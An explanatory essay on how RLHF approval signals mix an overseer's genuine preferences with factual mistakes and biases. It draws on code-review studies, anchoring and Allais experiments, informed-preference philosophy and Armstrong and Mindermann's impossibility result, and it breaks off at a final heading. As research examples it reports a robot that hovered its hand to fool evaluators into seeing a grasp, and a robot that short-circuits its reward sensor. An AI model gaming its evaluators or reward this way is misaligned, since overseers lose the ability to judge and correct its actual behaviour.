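# Separating an overseer's factual mistakes from their genuine preferences in approval signals

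## What an approval signal tells a system

Developers train many AI systems on the approval of a human overseer, who judges the system's behaviour. The overseer's ratings, comparisons and verdicts make up the approval signal. This signal reflects what the overseer wants, but also their false beliefs and faulty reasoning. A factual mistake is a false belief about what the system did or what will follow from it. A bias is a systematic fault in how the overseer gets from beliefs and wants to a verdict, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. The overseer's genuine preference is what they would still want without the mistakes, though people dispute which mistakes should be removed. A developer who wants to serve that preference without copying the errors has to infer it from the approval signal.

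### How approval trains a system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy, the rule for what it does in every situation, towards behaviour that earned more. This requires a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a good formula for how well an egg is scrambled or how helpful an answer is, so RLHF uses human judgement instead.

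*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) runs the method as a loop. A simulated robot, or a program playing an Atari game, acts in its environment, and a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, marking the better clip or a tie. The researchers train a neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The robot or program then trains to score well on the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. Contractors worked from a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per comparison on average. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, shows a robot that learned to do a backflip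 from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

Language model developers run much the same loop with text instead of clips. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the models shaped by RLHF or one of its variants. In the basic version, the reward model's training data includes the behaviour and the overseer's verdict on it, but not the overseer's reasons.

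### Working back from choices to wants

Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann choice: people pick the better option more often than the worse one, they slip at random, and the slips become rarer as the gap in quality widens. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(overseer picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))).

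The rationality parameter β sets how consistent the person's choices are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes choice as completely random when β is zero, with the person always taking the better option as β grows towards infinity.

Suppose A is worth 2 to an overseer and B is worth 1. If β, which sets how reliably the overseer picks the better option, is 1, they pick A about 73 per cent of the time. If β is 3, they pick A about 95 per cent of the time. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation, inferring the gap in value from the choices. If the overseer picks A in 73 of 100 comparisons and the engineer has set β to 1, the inferred gap is about 1. With β set to 3, the same choices give a gap of about a third, because they determine only the product of β and the gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since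 people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

Random errors do little harm because they average out. Lang and colleagues restate a 2023 result of Skalse and others that if the overseer sees everything and chooses according to the Boltzmann model, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every course of behaviour up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Systematic errors do not average out. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that a single fixed β assumes uniform noise, whereas cognitive biases push judgements in a consistent direction. If a bias makes the overseer pick A 73 times in 100, the fit still returns a reward gap of 1 in A's favour, and more comparisons only make that wrong estimate more precise.

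Inverse reinforcement learning applies similar reasoning to what people do rather than what they approve. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. The inverse problem starts from behaviour, such as a driver's choice of route, and searches for a reward function that would make it sensible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that even when the behaviour is optimal, a large set of reward functions fits it, including one that gives zero to everything. They called this problem degeneracy. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, later described both demonstrations and approval with the same Boltzmann formula by asking what the person was choosing between. The options are the two clips in a comparison, and everything the person could have done in a demonstration.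 A thumbs-up also has a hidden alternative, the behaviour the overseer expected, so Jeon and colleagues read approval as evidence that the system did at least as well as that. Nobody observes these hidden options, and an engineer who guesses them wrongly will infer the wrong reward.

### A verdict joins a belief to a valuation

In its basic form the formula contains the reward of what happened. People can only judge what they think happened.

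One of the robots from the 2017 work had the task of grasping an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators took this for a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, supply a simple way to write down what went wrong. Suppose the overseer cares about certain features of the behaviour and likes or dislikes each by some weight. Then

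true value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight),

verdict = sum over features of (believed strength × weight).

The robot hand example needs only one feature, whether the ball is in the grip, with a weight of 1. The hand wasn't holding the ball but the evaluator believed it was, so the feature's actual strength was 0 and its believed strength was 1. The behaviour was therefore worth 0, but the evaluator scored it 1. Ordinary RLHF credits that 1 to the behaviour in the clip, so the robot goes on hovering in front of balls. Lang and Forré propose crediting it to the behaviour the evaluator believed had happened, so that the same thumbs-up correctly counts as evidence that grasping is good.

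This works only if someone knows what the evaluator believed. An evaluator who knew the hand was hovering, and liked that, would have given the same thumbs-up, and crediting hovering would then have been right. A verdict depends on both the evaluator's beliefs and their preferences, and many combinations of the two can produce the same verdict.

OpenAI's remedy was to draw thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The lines corrected the evaluators' beliefs without changing their preferences. This works when the evaluators' view is poor. Lang and Forré also describe an overseer who has all the relevant information but can't work out what it implies, as with a long and doubtful mathematical proof. Visual aids like these lines would not help that overseer much.

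### Four readings of one approval

A code reviewer is often in that position. Imagine that a coding system proposes a patch, a set of code changes. The patch adds the feature the reviewer asked for, and the code is neat. But one line puts text typed by outside users straight into a database query, which is a security hole because a hostile user could type commands that the database would run. The reviewer has every line on screen and approves the patch.

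In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) examined 675 security-related code changes, drawn from more than 33,000 that AI agents had proposed, and found that projects still accepted many of the flawed ones. Approval of a flawed change has at least four possible explanations, and a system should learn something different from each.

A reviewer who approves a patch with a security hole may not have noticed the hole. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 146 people, most with at least three years of professional programming experience, reviewed a code change with a planted vulnerability. The instructions did not mention security, and 80 participants missed the vulnerability. When told that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, 20 of the 80 found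 it. Several explained that they had been checking whether the code worked. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made detection eight times as probable. Reviewers who overlook a hole believe they are approving the feature without it, so the system should treat their approval as evidence that they wanted the feature, but not as evidence in favour of the hole.

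A reviewer can also read the dangerous line, understand what it does, and take it for harmless. One of the participants who missed the planted vulnerability even after the warning wrote, on seeing the answer, that they had not known such code was a vulnerability. The same thing happened with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging library used in a great many business applications. Prechelt and Fischer (2026), in *More Secure Software Development via Cultural Analysis*, traced it through the project's records. An outsider submitted the feature in July 2013, and Ralph Goers, the project's founder and the most knowledgeable person available, merged it the next day with no sign of concern about security. The feature relied on a standard Java facility that could fetch code from a remote server and run it. Goers knew what he was merging but not that it could do this, and he told them years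 later that "nobody in their right minds" would expect it.

Prechelt and Fischer also found that the project strongly preferred more functionality over less. The merge therefore reflected both a genuine preference and a factual mistake, and a system that dismissed the approval as mistaken would miss the preference. The system should learn that the overseer likes new features, but the approval is not evidence of how much the overseer minds remote attackers.

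The reviewer may instead have approved the code because it was neat. In that case, they half noticed that the line was doubtful and would care about it on reflection, but let the code's general air of competence settle the decision. The evidence for this kind of influence comes from chat answers, not code, so it applies only loosely. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a statistical model fitted to people's votes between chat answers gave list items and bold text larger coefficients than length. That need not be a bias, since a list can be easier to read. In a small check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people judged 30 pairs of answers and favoured the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, but 60 verdicts are too few to distinguish that from an even split. The system should keep writing tidy code if the reviewer likes it for its own sake, but it should not conclude that tidiness makes up for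 a hole.

A reviewer may also see a security hole, understand it and approve the program anyway, because it is a demonstration that will run for one afternoon on a machine with no outside connection. This approval accurately reflects what the reviewer wants. The system should learn that this overseer accepts this sort of risk in this sort of setting, and "correcting" the verdict would override a decision that belonged to the reviewer. Developers do knowingly leave defects in place. In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied review discussions in four open-source projects and found that developers left unresolved 161 of the 539 security defects that reviewers had raised. Somebody gave a reason in 97 of those cases, most often (44 cases) that the defect was not worth fixing now. Another 33 came down to disagreement, and some of those developers held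 that the defect did not exist, so leaving a hole open after somebody has pointed it out is not always informed acceptance.

In each of these cases, the training record contains a patch and the word "approved". A reward model fitted to that record will give higher scores to similar patches, including ones with the same hole. Only the reviewer who accepted the risk would want that, and only for afternoon demonstrations. Collecting more approvals may not help, because a reviewer who never notices such holes will approve the same patches as one who never minds them. Varying the patches helps a little, because a reviewer swayed by neat code might reject the same hole in an ugly patch. But a reviewer who reads ugly code more slowly might also reject it, having spotted a hole they would otherwise have missed.

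A system that sees only what the overseer does and approves may be unable to separate the overseer's preferences from their mistakes. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn a person's values and their way of choosing together without further assumptions. The white lines and the warned reviewers suggest one way to get more evidence, by showing the overseer the missing fact and seeing whether the verdict changes. Asking for reasons afterwards is less reliable than it sounds. Prechelt and Fischer worked mainly from written records because people who have to explain an old decision tend to invent a rationale, and Goers, when the subject came up, could not remember why he had included the code that made the hole reachable from ordinary log messages.

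## Telling a factual mistake from a bias and from a preference

The reviewer's approval of the flawed patch had several possible explanations, and a system needs some way to decide what went wrong in a verdict, or whether anything did. Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether a choice served the person who made it. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, divide a decision into parts in a way that carries over to approval. A person has a set of options, X. Each option x leads to certain consequences with certain probabilities, F(x). The person also has a standard, u, for how good any such spread of consequences is. The best choice is then

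the x in X with the highest u(F(x)).

People can fail to choose the best option by their own standard in three ways. They can misunderstand the options or their consequences, and so act as if the probabilities were G(x) when they are F(x), which Bernheim and colleagues call characterization failure. They can rank the consequences by a standard v that isn't really theirs, which is judgment failure. Or they can understand everything and use the right standard but still not pick the best option, which is optimization failure.

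For an overseer, the options are the verdicts they could give. A factual mistake is a wrong F, as when the evaluator mistook the hovering robot hand for a grasping one. A bias pushes the verdict in a consistent direction, away from what u would favour, and can do so even when F is right. The genuine preference is u, together with the verdict that u favours when F is right.

These definitions assume that there is a u to find. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgment failure, and they use sugary drinks as an example. Suppose a critic claims that people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to health. The critic could show that drinkers care about health but don't think of it when they buy, that they hold false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't grasp what illness would do to their lives. Each of these is a failure to understand the consequences.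 If someone understands all the consequences and still prefers the drink, the critic has no further facts to offer.

Bernheim and colleagues also prefer the word "improvable" to "mistake". A choice is improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect reasoning would have chosen differently. The contractors who compared robot clips quickly may have used their time sensibly, so relying on first impressions was not a mistake, but a more careful judge with the same aims would have reversed some of their verdicts. Because the planner has only the person's information, a verdict can rest on a false belief and still not be improvable. For example, an evaluator watching a flat video of the robot's hand may have judged as well as anyone could from that video. The distinction matters for an AI system because it often knows more than the overseer, and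 may wrongly attribute a verdict to poor reasoning when the overseer only had poor information.

### Tests for a mistake

Nobody can observe u directly, so an outsider needs some sign that a verdict has departed from it. The simplest sign is that the verdict would change if the overseer knew the facts. By this test, approving the hovering hand was a mistake, because an evaluator who learned of the gap between hand and ball would withdraw the thumbs-up. The reviewer who knowingly accepted a security hole for an afternoon's demonstration was not mistaken, because telling them about the hole would not change their verdict. Engineers can sometimes run this test by telling people the facts and asking them again.

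But some people don't want to know certain facts. A journal editor might have a system remove the authors' names from submissions. If the editor saw the names, they would probably think better of a paper by somebody famous, but they want the verdict they give without the names to count. Similarly, a person might decline the result of a genetic test or not want to hear how a novel ends. We could repair the test for factual mistakes by counting only the facts that the person would want to take into account. That is probably right, but it means that somebody has to know what the person wants before deciding what they were mistaken about.

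Regret is another sign that an approval didn't reflect an overseer's genuine preference. Suppose an overseer approves an assistant's furious reply to a colleague and winces at it the next morning. They knew every relevant fact when they approved it, so the facts test doesn't detect the problem, but their regret does. However, people also regret good bets that lose. Somebody who turns down $20 for a 90 per cent chance of $30 and gets nothing may well be sorry, though the choice was reasonable. People also can't regret a mistake until they find out about it, so Ralph Goers couldn't regret the Log4j hole during the years it went unnoticed.

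One could instead ask whether the person would disown the reasoning on reflection. This works for the reviewer swayed by neat code, who would probably agree that neatness was a bad reason. But people can't disown reasoning they don't recognise in themselves, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point to evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. If the reviewer sincerely believes they checked the logic, they won't see any bad reasoning to disown.

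The last test is whether the choice breaks a rule of rationality. If somebody takes $24 when they could have had $25, with nothing else at stake, they have made an error. Likewise, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. The test is attractive for approval data because an engineer can apply it without asking the overseer anything. But it can classify a genuine preference as an error or miss a real error, as two well-known experiments show.

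### Anchored bids

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments on how people value ordinary products and simple experiences. The best known took place in a marketing class of 55 MBA students at MIT, according to Ariely's account in HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*. The goods included wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment worth between $10 and $100, as the researchers recall in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a price, so 60 became $60, and said whether they would pay that much for each item. Then they bid for the items in an auction. Ariely told Marketplace (*Predictably irrational*, 2008) that students with low digits bid much lower.

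The students had the products in front of them and knew that the number came from their own social security card. No missing fact would have corrected the bids, so they pass the facts test. They also pass the rules test, because after the first valuation people valued other things sensibly in relation to it, bidding more for better goods and for larger amounts. In an invented example, a student with low digits might bid $10 for an ordinary wine and $15 for a better one, while a student with high digits bids $30 and $45. Both sets of bids are orderly, and Ariely and colleagues say that this order can create the illusion of stable underlying preferences. They also say that experience with a product did not reduce the effect.

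Reflection does better here, since hardly any student would say that their social security number was a good reason to pay more for wine. But rejecting that reason doesn't give the student a better price. If the student already had a price in mind and the digits raised or lowered it, a system could in principle correct for their effect and recover the genuine preference. If the student had no price in mind, the digits supplied one, and removing their effect leaves no price to recover. Ariely and colleagues lean toward the second reading, since they conclude that market demand need not reveal true preferences in any sense that should guide decisions.

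Even on the first reading, the effect of anchoring is hard to subtract. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why anchoring should be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and whether anyone could measure it in one person when the evidence is a pattern across a class. The size of the effect is also in doubt. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) repeated the manipulation with ordinary goods and found only very weak anchoring. It found none with lotteries.

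Still, the bids aren't entirely arbitrary, because both students in the invented example bid more for the better wine than for the ordinary one, by the same proportion. If people rate AI answers in the same way, a score out of ten may depend heavily on whatever came first, while their ranking of the answers is more trustworthy. That would be a reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores, though anchored prices are only indirect evidence about ratings of text.

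### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the 1950s that has the opposite problem. In the first, a person chooses between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, the choice is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of five million in the second.

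Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, nobody can do both. Write u(1), u(5) and u(0) for how much the person values one million, five million and nothing. Preferring the certain million means that

u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0),

and taking 0.89 × u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0).

Preferring the chance of five million in the second choice means that

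0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0),

and taking 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1),

which contradicts the first result. No values for the three outcomes fit both choices.

The choices break a rule, but it is much less clear that the people who make them are mistaken, since they can know every probability and prize. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the problem in 1974 and found that people disagreed about which answer was rational. When the researchers argued for one answer, some people changed their minds. The result of reflection therefore depends on who is reflecting and what they have just heard.

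People who defend the choices argue that ending up with nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million than after a long shot. If that is part of what the person cares about, "nothing" is a different outcome in the two cases, the two sides of the sum no longer share a u(0), and the contradiction goes away. Defenders of the rule reply that with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, no choice would ever break it. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, so we can't use the rule to judge whether the choices are mistaken until someone has decided which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about. Economists have a similar disagreement. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein reports that some opponents of paternalism think people have complex aims and that what outsiders see as a mistake might not be one.

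A system that "corrected" the Allais choices would impose expected utility theory on a person who may have rejected it. Armstrong and Mindermann count shared judgements about what is rational among the normative assumptions that a system cannot derive from any amount of observation.

### Wants that rest on a belief

Some wants exist only because the person believes something false. Suppose a woman asks a household system to order flowers every month for a particular grave because she believes her husband is buried there, when he is actually buried in the next row. If she learned this, she would no longer want flowers on that grave, but she would still want them on her husband's, which is the more basic want behind her request. A system that knows where he is buried can serve that want with little guesswork, since she would almost certainly agree that it is what she wants.

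Other cases have no such substitute. Suppose a man asks the system to plan his meals around religious rules because he believes God requires it. If that belief were false, his wish to obey would have no object, and much else in his life would lose its basis too. Anyone who defines his genuine preference as whatever survives the removal of false beliefs has to decide whether his religion is true before planning his meals. It would surely be better for the system to follow the rules, partly because the truth of his belief is an open question in a way that the position of a grave isn't, and partly because he has built a life around the belief and would not accept a system's opinion as grounds for ignoring it.

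Words that mix fact and value, such as "harmful", cause a related difficulty. Suppose two overseers read an answer that gives drug users advice about safer doses, and only one of them marks it harmful. She may expect it to lead to more overdoses, which evidence could disprove. Or she may think it wrong to discuss drug use without condemning it, whatever the effect on overdoses. Her label would be the same either way. If she holds both views, she may keep the label after seeing a study in which such advice reduced deaths, and that wouldn't prove she had ignored the evidence. A developer can learn more by asking separately what she expects to happen and how bad that would be. The separation isn't perfect, since whether something counts as an injury or an insult can itself depend on values, but it at least shows which part of a disagreement evidence could resolve.

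### True preferences as informed preferences

Philosophers and economists have long tried to define a person's real wants by imagining the person better informed. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, even if they come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and other hostile wants when adding up what is good for society, although better information might not remove them.

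In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt argued that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. But vividness can itself change desires. Dwelling on what happens to food in the gut could put someone off their dinner, and it would be odd to conclude that they had been wrong to want it.

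Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values* (both 1986), avoids some of this by making the informed self an adviser. A person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. This version also allows for people who prefer not to know something, since the informed editor, who has seen the authors' names, can still want the actual editor to judge without them.

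David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single person could be informed in the way these theories need. To properly compare two ways of living, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. But an adviser who has sampled many lives can't also experience what it is like to have known only one village, because part of that experience is not knowing anything else. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted the adviser's authority, because taking in so much information might change someone's character and concerns so deeply that they become, in effect, another person, and it isn't obvious why anybody should defer to that person's wishes.

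Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a similar complaint against economists in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that economists who want to correct people's errors picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, whose preferences should appear once the errors are removed. Nothing in psychology, they argued, supports this inner agent. The picture is tempting in cases like one Hausman gives in *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2025), where the value a person places on a mug doubles when somebody gives it to them, though it shouldn't. But Infante and colleagues argued that a person with unlimited attention, memory and self-control may still want the cake more when it stands at the front of the counter, because the sight of it affects how they feel, and good reasoning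 doesn't determine which position of the cake reveals the true desire.

These objections are stronger the further one moves from the actual person. A reviewer who learns that one line of code exposes a database is still the same reviewer, and neither Sobel nor Rosati gives any reason to distrust what they say next. A system that corrects one belief at a time can often check its correction with the overseer. It can't do this when it reasons about what an ideal overseer would want, because no actual reviewer has all the relevant facts, perfect calm and flawless reasoning.

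### Three detectors and their disagreements

Bernheim and colleagues tested whether researchers can tell improvable choices from real preferences in practice. Their experiments covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, mostly about small gambles. In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online each made 20 choices. A typical one offered $25 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $30. A scaled-down version cut both chances to a fifth, offering a 20 per cent chance of $25 or a 16 per cent chance of $30. Expected utility theory requires the same choice in both versions, as it does in the Allais paradox, but many people switch.

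The safer amount was always a dollar above or below the gamble's average payout, so somebody who cared only about averages would have taken it half the time. People who described each option before choosing took the certain amount 74 per cent of the time in the full-size version, and the safer option was 15 percentage points less popular in the scaled-down version. To test whether the caution and the switching were errors, the researchers also built riskless versions of the tasks, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same sum, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30. One option in each riskless task paid more, so choosing the other was a mistake.

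The first method checks whether people understand what they are choosing. They filled in a table with the odds and the prize for each colour of ticket, and a wrong table was taken as evidence that the choice was a mistake. People got 11 per cent of the tables for the risky tasks wrong. But those who got them right chose the certain amount slightly more often than those who got them wrong (75 against 67 per cent), and they also showed stronger switching. By this method, caution and switching count as preferences. However, the method misses some mistakes. In the riskless versions of the tasks, about a quarter of the plainly wrong choices came with a correct table. Some of these people may have distrusted their own arithmetic and picked the option that needed none.

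The second method asks people how confident they are, from 0 to 100, and treats low confidence as a sign of a poor choice. In a group that chose before filling in any tables, people reported confidence below 50 in 11 per cent of the risky choices. They took the safe option in only 43 per cent of these low-confidence choices, against 78 per cent of the rest. So by this method the gamblers are the ones in error, the opposite of what the switching suggested. The researchers then asked 600 new people to rate possible reasons for low confidence. In only 22 per cent of risky choices did a top-rated reason suggest a poor decision, such as not having understood the options. In half of them, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might not pay off. Low confidence therefore has the same problem as regret, since people's doubts are often about their luck.

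The third method is to look for the same pattern in a setting where it is certainly a mistake. In the group that filled in the tables afterwards, people took the certain amount in 76 per cent of the risky tasks and the matching option in 64 per cent of the riskless twins, with similar switching in both. This method would therefore class caution and switching as errors, but many people had mistaken the twins for gambles. When people had to fill in the tables first, 12 per cent of the tables for riskless tasks described a risk that wasn't there. People chose the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time in those tasks and 53 per cent of the time in the other riskless tasks, close to the even split that correct answers would give. People had mostly been applying their ordinary attitude to risk to tasks they had misread, which is not evidence that the attitude itself is a mistake.

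Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither of the broader methods can be relied on yet, and that checking people's understanding is more trustworthy but misses a good deal. The gambles were small and the setting was far from AI oversight, but I expect the problems to be worse in oversight, because a code review has no riskless version with a known right answer. The table transfers best. Before the verdict, a developer could ask the reviewer what the patch does with text typed by outside users. A wrong answer would show that the approval rests on a factual mistake, and would also record the false belief, which Lang and Forré's method needs. The developer has to know which questions to ask, though, because wrong answers about things the reviewer doesn't care about will have had no effect on the verdict.

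The researchers also think false alarms are worse than misses, because an outsider may use a flagged choice to justify overruling somebody. They therefore exclude flagged choices from the evidence and don't replace them with guesses. They also don't treat unflagged choices as proven sound. A cautious system could handle approvals the same way, but it would learn less from each one.

### Was there a preference to recover?

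All of this assumes that the overseer had a preference when giving the verdict. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) casts some doubt on that, using a method that psychologists first tried with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better answer in each pair. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

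One participant had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. The justification page presented the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as their choice. The participant praised it for its specific and accurate information, defending a factual mistake they might not otherwise have endorsed.

The swap came after the choice, so the 91 per cent shows how poorly people keep track of what they chose. It doesn't show that they chose without good reasons, because people can forget a well-reasoned choice. The written justifications are more informative. Wu had language models sort them by which answer their content matched, with manual checks. In 34.5 per cent of the swapped trials, the justification fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. In 21 per cent it fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5 per cent it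 was too vague to tell, along the lines of "Good response. I like it". So some of the original judgement survived in at least a third of cases, and people adopted the substitute as their own in about a fifth. The vague justifications could belong to either group.

Wu points out that real annotation differs from the experiment. Annotators usually don't have to write reasons, and they can often see both answers, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Nobody swaps labels in ordinary practice, so the figure isn't an error rate for training data. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, and this is more direct evidence of instability. Some of the disagreement must come from people who firmly want different things.

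One could separate firm disagreement from preferences made up on the spot by asking the same people about the same pairs some weeks later, which Wu leaves for future work. The results would matter most for close pairs, because overseers are least likely to have had a settled view on them and reward models seem to depend heavily on them. When Wu trained reward models after reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs where the two answers scored closest, the models lost nearly all of the signal. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent with the widest gaps did much less harm.

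An overseer's first verdict may influence the second. In earlier studies that Wu cites, people who accepted a swapped face as the one they had chosen were influenced by it when they chose again later. A second verdict that agrees with the first may therefore reflect a preference the overseer already had, or one created by giving the first verdict.

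## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

Even if an overseer has settled preferences and a system can watch them for as long as it likes, the system can't work out from behaviour alone what the overseer wants and where they go wrong. In a 2018 NeurIPS paper, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the system also needs an assumption about how the overseer gets from wants to actions. They then argued that the most obvious assumption, that the simplest explanation is the right one, doesn't solve the problem. The proof is one line long and hard to fault, but critics have attacked the argument about simplicity, which rests partly on a conjecture.

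### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns it into the person's policy, π. In symbols,

p(R) = π.

A perfectly rational person's planner p finds the best policy for any reward function R. A real person's planner also includes their haste, biases and false beliefs, because p covers everything between wanting and acting. A reviewer might approve a flawed patch because they overlooked the flaw, which is a fact about p, or because they don't mind it, which is a fact about R.

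An observer has to work backwards from π to a pair (p, R) that produces it, which Armstrong and Mindermann call compatible with the policy. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the world responds to every action. In code review, the observer would know the reviewer's verdict on every possible patch, when tired and when fresh, before a warning and after one. No developer will know this much about a reviewer, but the assumption makes the result stronger, because if an observer can't determine what the reviewer wants from the complete policy, they can't determine it from a few thousand verdicts either.

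### One line of proof

Theorem 1 of the paper is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this planner indifferent. A reviewer who follows a checklist comes close to it. In a hypothetical example, three reviewers each see three patches. Rejecting a patch is worth 0 to all of them, and approving it is worth the amount in the table.

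| Reviewer | Patch 1: safe new feature | Patch 2: same feature with a security hole | Patch 3: breaks the program | How the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1 | −1 | Approves any patch worth more than 0 |
| Indifferent | 1 | −1 | −1 | Follows a checklist that passes any patch whose new feature works |
| Anti-rational | −1 | −1 | 1 | Gives whichever verdict is worse by their own standard |

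All three reviewers approve patches 1 and 2 and reject patch 3, but a system built to serve them should treat them very differently. The rational reviewer would be equally happy with patch 1 or patch 2. The reviewer with the checklist would be better off without patch 2, because they care about security holes, which the checklist omits. The anti-rational reviewer would be happiest with the broken program. The first two kinds of reviewer are common, but the third is not expected in practice.

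A developer might try to separate mistakes from preferences by pointing out the hole and asking again. If the reviewer then withdraws their approval, this looks like a corrected factual mistake, but the reviewer may also have no objection to holes and simply want to please whoever gave the warning. Having an anonymous tool give the warning could separate these two explanations. However, each test adds an entry to the policy, and Theorem 1 applies to the longer policy too. A reviewer whose checklist includes "reject anything that somebody has warned about" fits the results whatever their preferences are. Treating the second verdict as the genuine preference therefore requires assuming that people come closer to what they want when they know more, which is a good assumption but doesn't follow from the verdicts.

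### How much the ignorance can cost

A system that can't identify the reward function might still look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever reward function is right. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that limits how far this can work. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), the source of that result, studies systems whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as a similar signal, distorted by the planner.

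The result concerns regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one:

regret of π under R = value of the best policy under R − value of π under R.

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Take the reward function R with the widest gap between the value of its best policy, M, and the value of its worst, m. Whatever policy the system follows, it earns some value v under R. Under −R it earns −v, and the best it could have earned is −m. Its regret is then

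M − v under R, and v − m under −R.

These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of M − m. No policy can have a regret larger than M − m under any reward function. Every policy therefore risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

The rational and anti-rational reviewers illustrate the bound because their reward functions are opposite. A system that writes patch 1 has no regret if it serves the rational reviewer, but with the anti-rational one it earns −1 where it could have earned 1, a regret of 2. Tossing a coin to choose between patches 1 and 3 gives an expected regret of 1 with either reviewer, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret across the two.

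This is a worst case, and the proof gives no reason to think it likely. Everitt and colleagues didn't find the result surprising, since if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. In their example, the shower robot decides to bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the reward for cakes is corrupt and the reward for the shower is correct. They took this as a reason to state precisely how the observed and true rewards are related. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that this part of it was not new, and still thought so after reading their reply. The reviewer thought the argument about simplicity was the important contribution.

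### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

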